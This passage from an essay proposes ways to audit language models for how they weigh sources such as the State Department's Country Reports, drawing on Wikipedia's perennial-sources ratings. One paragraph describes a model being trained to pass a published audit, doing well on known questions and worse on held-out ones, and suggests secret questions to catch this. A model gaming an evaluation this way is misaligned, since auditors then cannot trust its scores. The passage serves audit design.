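Wikipedia has already solved part of this problem in public. Its volunteer editors keep a page on "perennial sources," which summarizes their past decisions about outlets they have repeatedly argued over. The main ratings run from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" to "generally unreliable" and "deprecated." Editors should almost never use a deprecated source. Each entry gives a short explanation and links to the arguments behind the rating, and any editor can start a new discussion to change it.

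In some of the entries, editors consider the kind of claim as well as the outlet, rather than giving the outlet a single trust score. They have judged China's state news agency, Xinhua, to be generally reliable for facts, except on subjects where the Chinese government has a reason to spread propaganda. They have rated Amnesty as generally reliable for facts but advised naming it as the source of its opinions in controversial cases.

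A developer or an audit team could keep a similar record for official reports. In an entry for the Country Reports covering 2024, they might note that the State Department dropped certain subjects, that readers shouldn't treat its silence on them as reassurance, and that the summary of the El Salvador chapter conflicts with the rest of that chapter. They would date the entry and include their evidence, and the department could submit a public objection.

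Wikipedia publishes its source ratings, but people still dispute them. When editors decided in 2017 to stop using the *Daily Mail* in most cases, the newspaper called the decision a politically motivated attempt to stifle the free press. In 2024, editors rated the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that fights antisemitism, as generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The League and dozens of other Jewish organizations objected. Larry Sanger, who helped found Wikipedia, has called for an end to its source blacklists, arguing that they exclude conservative outlets.

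These critics have a point, since a small group of volunteers who don't represent the public can settle a rating that affects millions of readers. But the arguments are public, so critics can identify the evidence they dispute and ask for a new decision, which they can't do with weights inside a model.

The list also complicates audits that use Wikipedia as an answer key, as Li and colleagues did. The editors' source ratings affect the content of Wikipedia's articles, so a model may score higher partly because it favors the same sources as the editors.

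### What an audit can't settle

Nobody knows the right answer to most disputed questions, so the label swap can show that a government's name changed a model's response, but not that the response became less accurate. Auditors can partly solve this by using reports that contradict themselves. For example, the department's summary on El Salvador conflicts with evidence later in the same chapter. Auditors can give a model the whole chapter and count how often it repeats the summary without the contrary evidence, which they can call a mistake without knowing what happened in the prisons.

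Developers could also train a model to pass the audit. If auditors publish all their questions, the next version may handle those well and similar ones badly. Auditors should publish only half of their questions and keep writing new claims about invented prisons. If a model follows its developer's rule on 90% of the published questions but only 70% of the secret ones, it has probably learned the published questions rather than the rule.

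An audit can go out of date unnoticed, because a developer can change the model, its instructions or its search system without announcing it. Khan and colleagues found that two versions of the same Llama model, which differed only in their later training, had markedly different source preferences. Auditors should record the date and version of every test and repeat a small fixed set of questions every few weeks. They should also test an open-weight model that they can download and keep unchanged. If its scores shift too, the cause is probably a change in the grading.

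Auditors have politics and interests that can influence which countries they count as allies, which abuses they ask about and what they count as accepting a claim. Waight and colleagues disclosed many financial and professional ties to technology companies, including one researcher's new job at Google DeepMind. Disclosure helps readers judge a team's motives, but it doesn't correct a slanted set of questions.

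A better protection is to have people who disagree design the audit together. Someone who thinks the shorter Country Reports are an improvement and someone who thinks they are propaganda could write the questions and agree in advance on what each result would mean. They should publish the model's full answers along with the scores, so that critics can regrade the answers.
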